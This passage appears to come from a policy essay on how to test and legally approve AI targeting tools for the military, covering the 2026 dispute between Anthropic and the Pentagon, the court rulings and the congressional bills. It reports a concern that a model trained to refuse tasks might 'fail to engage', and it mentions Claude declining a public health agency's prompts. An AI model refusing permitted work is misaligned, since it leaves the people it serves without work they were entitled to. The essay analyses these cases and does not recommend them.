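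*Large Language Models and International Law*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, proposes wider uses for models, including identifying and interpreting the law, drafting texts, assessing whether particular acts are legal and sorting large collections of documents for courts. One of its case studies tests whether models can find persistent objectors, which are states that have opposed a customary rule consistently enough to be exempt from it. A reviewer could use a similar search to collect government statements that help show whether a rule binds his country. He could check each statement against the original, but he would need another method to find those the model missed.

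Armed forces are already introducing tools that could give legal advice on operations. *Legaid*, a University of Amsterdam research project on military legal assistants, reports that the US military requires its officers to use the chatbot platform GenAI.mil and that the Dutch have built their own model, DefGPT. The project's researchers expect commanders to ask such systems for legal assessments of planned operations, and worry about how officers will use the answers when time is short and information is incomplete.

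The US Air Force funded an earlier project to help military lawyers check the slides and images in a target file. Alex Heit of VISIMO, which was developing the tool, told Federal News Network that the AI might verify that a target was the right one, but a person would make the decision. He suggested that another review might have prevented the bombing of a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which he blamed on mistaken coordinates. That is plausible if the tool can compare the coordinates with an independent list of hospitals, but less so if it reads only the target file. The project was still a proof of concept, and Heit offered no results.

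The Dutch and American examples both concern advice on operations. A weapons review is less urgent, which makes it a better place to try a language model. The model could compare the vendor's description of a system with the test reports and list every difference, such as a manual that allows night use when all the tests took place by day. A lawyer can confirm such a difference in minutes. The model could also draft questions for the engineers or suggest treaties that the reviewer has overlooked.

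A government with an archive of old reviews could measure how well a model spots problems in test reports. Staff could remove one important fact, such as the weather during the trials, from each of 300 reports and count how often the model noticed the gap. They could also compare lawyers who had the model's help with lawyers who didn't. The lawyers should write down their own concerns before reading the model's list, because seeing the list first may discourage them from looking for other problems.

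Testers can check whether a draft quotes Article 57 correctly, but they have no answer key for its legal conclusion about whether a proposed use of new software involves all feasible precautions. If the model under review or a closely related one wrote the draft, the reviewer has even less reason to treat the draft's conclusion as a second opinion.

### A vendor's submission

Suppose a vendor seeks approval for a language model that looks for outdated target records. The submission contains a confidence figure and a written reason for each answer, a score of 99.5% on 10,000 generated files, and a draft legal review. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the public should not have to trust companies' assurances, and that states must verifiably show that they use such tools lawfully. The reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence than the vendor's assurances or the model's statements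 about its own reliability.

He should begin with real files whose correct answers the army has established independently. If the model passes a large enough test on them, the result is evidence of a low miss rate on similar files, even if nothing else in the submission is reliable. The same test would show how accurate the model's confidence figures are. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, the army can still use the figures by displaying 75% instead, provided it has enough cases and the new files resemble the old ones.

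The score of 99.5% can't replace the real files, but the 50 failures behind it deserve a close look. If most of them involve one kind of document, the reviewer could exclude that kind from the approval or order more tests. He can also use the written reasons to find documents worth reading. If the draft legal review lists snow among the tested conditions, a lawyer has to find the results of the snow trials before she repeats the claim.

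## Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?

In the United States, the Pentagon mostly decides for itself whether results like those of the snow trials are good enough. It sets the standard for each program, runs most of the tests and keeps the results. In 2026 Anthropic tried to reserve a small part of the decision for itself in its contract, and the Pentagon responded by barring the company's products. Congress has drafted rules on what the Pentagon must test, but they don't appear to include a maximum error rate.

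A vendor, a commander, a test office and a legislature each know something the others don't, so they should share the decision about whether the evidence is good enough. When two of them each claim that decision for themselves, the result can be a dispute like the one with Anthropic.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses".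 Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the restrictions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

The company proposed the limit on surveillance because it thought the relevant law had not caught up with what AI can do. It objected to autonomous weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might cause. In an email on 15 January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

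That judgement is consistent with the public experiments, but it was general. The passages Lin quotes contain no error rate, and Anthropic did not specify a test result that would change its mind.

The restriction on autonomous warfare apparently didn't stop an analyst from asking Claude which of 300 sites to strike first, as long as a person then made the decision. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, nobody would have had to show that Claude was reliable enough for the work it reportedly did in Maven.

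### The case for "all lawful uses"

Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services must permit any lawful use. He argued that officials who answer to the president decide how the country fights, and that a software company should not have a veto. Amodei accepted part of this. He said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it switch to another supplier.

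Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more practical reason. He swore that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose this, the Pentagon had good reason to refuse, because a crew with seconds to stop a missile wouldn't have time to call.

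But the argument about authority doesn't establish whether a model is good enough for a particular use. That is partly a legal question, because an officer who relies on Claude without knowing how often it is wrong may not be taking all feasible precautions. Under a contract that allows all lawful uses, whoever in the Pentagon decides what is lawful therefore also decides whether the model is reliable enough. For decision-support software, there may be no one who decides this before a strike, because the department's policy requires legal reviews only of weapons.

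### Who could see what

Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude and how the model behaved in the company's own tests. But it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score Claude Gov recorded for each one. It also could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version before approving it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests.

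Suppose Claude mislabels 4% of civilian sites as military when it reads Persian property records. Anthropic might know that Claude is weak in Persian. Only the Pentagon could know that its analysts submit 500 such records a day, which would produce 20 wrong labels a day. Someone would need both facts to decide whether to stop using Claude for the task.

So both sides were claiming to judge evidence they only partly held. Anthropic ruled out a use it could never have observed, while the Pentagon wanted to rely on its own judgement about a model whose training it couldn't inspect.

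The Pentagon's position had another weakness. In a four-page memo, Michael called Claude a "black box" that might hide biases or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. If the Pentagon's tests can't find such faults in Claude, they probably can't find them in Grok or GPT either, and those tests would be poor grounds for letting any of these models choose targets. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than comparable models. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.

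### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published at the time allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, so it can change how much the clause forbids. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same even if the Pentagon had revised or cancelled Directive 3000.09.

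OpenAI said it would also run its models in the cloud behind its own safety software. In principle, that arrangement could let a vendor see more of how a customer uses the model than Anthropic could. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the news site The Information published. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion needs some discounting. But a request to identify the vehicle in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to an armed drone, so software that checks only the request can't determine which rule applies.

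### Two statutes and two rulings

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

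Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude. The parties still kept negotiating, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close".

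National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 of title 10 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

Lin suspended the government's actions in March, and on 27 August she ruled the section 3252 designation unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found nothing to suggest that the company would sabotage its own model.

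The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, citing the danger of "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage".

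Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The judges also seem to have considered different stages of a model's life cycle. Lin stressed that the military's restrictions existed only on paper and that Anthropic couldn't change a model after delivery, while Katsas stressed that the company could build restrictions into a model during training. Both points are true, since Anthropic can't change the version the Pentagon already has but could train the next one to refuse more.

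The Pentagon could test a new version for refusals. If the version completed 299 independent and representative military tasks without refusing any, that would support a claim that it refuses fewer than 1%. Lin pointed out that the government's record did not explain why testing before deployment would be inadequate. One possible reason is that a saboteur would design a fault to stay hidden during tests. Ordinary refusals are much easier to find, and the known example was of this kind. In 2025, Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version.

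Both courts ruled on what the statutes and the constitution allow, not on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The appeals court's decision leaves the judgement about risk to the Pentagon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account, but Michael may have been describing older or commercial terms.

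### Will vendors still report bad results?

The ruling could discourage other companies from telling the Pentagon when they find their models unreliable for some task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI. On that reasoning, a vendor could safely report that its model mislabels 4% of Persian records, provided it lets the Pentagon decide how to respond. But Hegseth also attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" when he announced the designation, so a cautious company lawyer might not want to rely on that distinction. Congress could protect vendors that report test failures to the government, even if they also try to restrict how it uses their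 products.

### What the Senate bills would accept as proof

In May and June 2026, several senators introduced bills on military AI. Just Security compared the bills, which differ considerably in the evidence they would require.

| Sponsors | Evidence required | What the bill leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elissa Slotkin | An error rate no higher than that of human operators, as a condition for waiving a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement | Which errors count, and how to measure the human rate |
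| Adam Schiff | Tests in operational settings with a realistic civilian presence, and assessments of how people and software work together | The result needed to pass |
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Certification and testing throughout a system's life | The benchmarks, and who does the testing |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs, and audit records for high-consequence uses | Errors the software makes with confidence |
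| Mark Kelly | Design features, tests and training that help operators understand a weapon, and records of targeting decisions | How much understanding is enough |

Slotkin's bill comes closest to a numerical standard, but software can match human operators' overall error rate while making more of the mistakes that matter most. Suppose human operators examine 1,000 vehicles, wrongly flag 2 farm trucks and miss 18 launchers, while software wrongly flags 18 farm trucks and misses 2 launchers. Both make 20 errors, so the software would pass, although it puts nine times as many farmers in danger. The bill would need separate limits for wrongly flagged vehicles and missed targets.

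Gillibrand's escalation rule would save reviewers time if the software's confidence scores showed when it was likely to be wrong. The well-calibrated model gave 90% confidence to 100 of the screening system's flags and 10% to the other 99. If the low-confidence flags went to a person, he would see 89 wrong ones. Another ten would remain among the high-confidence flags, which a busy unit might approve without checking. The rule wouldn't have helped much at Minab either, because confidence in the military classification reportedly stayed high throughout.

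Schiff's tests would provide the most useful evidence about civilian harm. They would apply however the Pentagon buys the software, including through a fast-track program. His bill also requires a named commander to be accountable for each attack or class of attacks. But the tests have no pass mark, so two officials could lawfully reach opposite decisions from the same results.

The bill by Coons and Reed would let the secretary of defense exempt a weapon from some legal and review requirements if he finds it "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, a person supervises it continuously, and Congress is told and doesn't object. The secretary would need good test results to make that finding honestly, so the exemption shouldn't become a way to avoid producing them.

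Kelly and Tom Cotton also sponsored a bill that would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the people who use it, including when it makes them worse at their jobs. The study would not certify any system, but it could measure how well working analysts catch a machine's mistakes, a measurement missing from the public evidence.

### The 2027 defence authorisation bills

Parts of these proposals went into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. Section 1647 would cover autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Officials would review a system's design for human oversight and for the risk to "nontargets", then review the system again and update its legal review before it is fielded. Testers would have to test the system in realistic conditions and check that it resists interference. The Pentagon would sort systems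 into two risk tiers, each with its own required level of human judgement, and keep a repository of failures.

If Section 1647 covers software like Maven, it would close much of the gap left by Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapons. But its wording is not ideal for Maven, which doesn't use force. The section requires that people can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to stop "the use of force by the system". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander meets this requirement simply by being able to decline a strike, even if he doesn't know how often Maven is wrong.

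Section 1653 directs the secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. It would help investigators establish who was responsible for a wrongful strike, but it doesn't require anyone to show beforehand that a system works.

The Senate bill also adopts Slotkin's bans without her waiver, which makes the ban on autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement stricter. Omitting it also seems to remove the comparison with human error rates, which was a condition of the waiver and the nearest thing to a numerical standard in any of these bills.

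Section 1524 of the House bill would instead make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's text names operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the extension would be a "big change". The new rules would have to cover testing, training, human intervention and auditable records.

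That language plainly includes Maven. It may include too much, because "materially" limits only the word "influence". An AI program that translates weather reports arguably supports decisions about force without influencing them much. Section 1524 also requires the Pentagon to sort systems into categories, so it could put such programs in a category with light requirements. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries about how quickly officials would loosen the restrictions as the technology improves.

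Section 1524 would leave the Pentagon to write the detailed standards, and the Pentagon could set them low. The Senate's approach puts more of the requirements in law, where a secretary can't revise them by memo. A final bill with the House's scope and the Senate's testing duties would be better than either version.

Nobody can yet say whether Congress will pass one. The House approved its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Democrats then won control of both chambers of the next Congress in November, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disagreements over spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine predicted that the policy bill and the spending bill will "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). Negotiators were still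 working on the final version on 28 November (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*).

Congress has therefore not yet enacted or rejected any of the sections on AI. If it doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to start again.

### Vendor, commander, test office or Congress?

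A vendor knows better than anyone how it built a model, but it knows the least about what happens after an analyst acts on the output. It also wants to sell the product, so its admission that a model isn't ready is easier to believe than its assurance of readiness. Anthropic's warning deserves more weight than a sales claim because it cost the company business, although Anthropic may also benefit from a reputation for caution. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

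Vendors should have to disclose what they know about failures and should be free to decline a sale. But they are a poor choice to make the final decision, since voters can't remove them and they don't command the attack under the law of war.

The commander has that responsibility. He knows how important the target is and what harm a delay might do, and no test office can know either in advance. But he is also the person under the most pressure to act, and he sees too few cases to judge the software. Suppose he approves 30 strikes on the advice of a system that is wrong 2% of the time. There is about a 55% chance that none of the 30 is a mistake, and even if one is, he may never find out. He will probably conclude from experience that the system is excellent.

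His superiors see more cases, but the Pentagon has assigned few people to the problem. Bot Mutiny summarises an October GAO audit, which found that the department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In February 2026, only three of its ten authorised jobs in the field were filled.

An independent test office can examine many more cases than a commander sees and compare them with what investigators later found. Its staff also don't lose their jobs if a program runs late. The existing office has lost much of its staff and oversees only some programs, so it would need more people and a legal right to see prompts, outputs and damage assessments. It would also need information from vendors about training.

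Testers, however, have their own incentives. Nobody blames them when an enemy launcher fires because the army was still waiting for a targeting system to be approved, so a testing office with a veto could keep asking for one more trial. The office should decide whether the evidence supports a claimed error rate. Whether that rate is acceptable is a different kind of question, because it involves weighing civilians' lives against soldiers' lives and military success.

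Elected representatives have the best claim to decide, in general terms, whether the evidence is good enough. Congress can require a standard, pay for the tests and question officials under oath. But it can't read thousands of target files, and most members have little training in statistics. It depends on others for information, which the president has recently made harder to get. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and coordinate with it, when Congress makes requests about their work. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a separate Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

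Congress could require each program that finds, nominates or checks targets to set its own maximum error rates before testing, so it doesn't need to write one rate for every system. A senior official would sign the limits, and the program would report them to the armed services committees with the test results. The committees could read the figures in secret if publishing them would help an enemy. An official who set a limit of 20%, for example, would at least have to defend it to people outside the department.

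For example, the program office for the model that looks for outdated target records might commit in advance to the 628-file test, which allows no more than two misses. The vendor would hand over its failure data. If the model missed nine files, the test office would report that it had failed, and no commander could approve it on his own authority, even under time pressure. He could still ask the secretary of defense for a waiver, and Congress would receive both his reasons and the test result.
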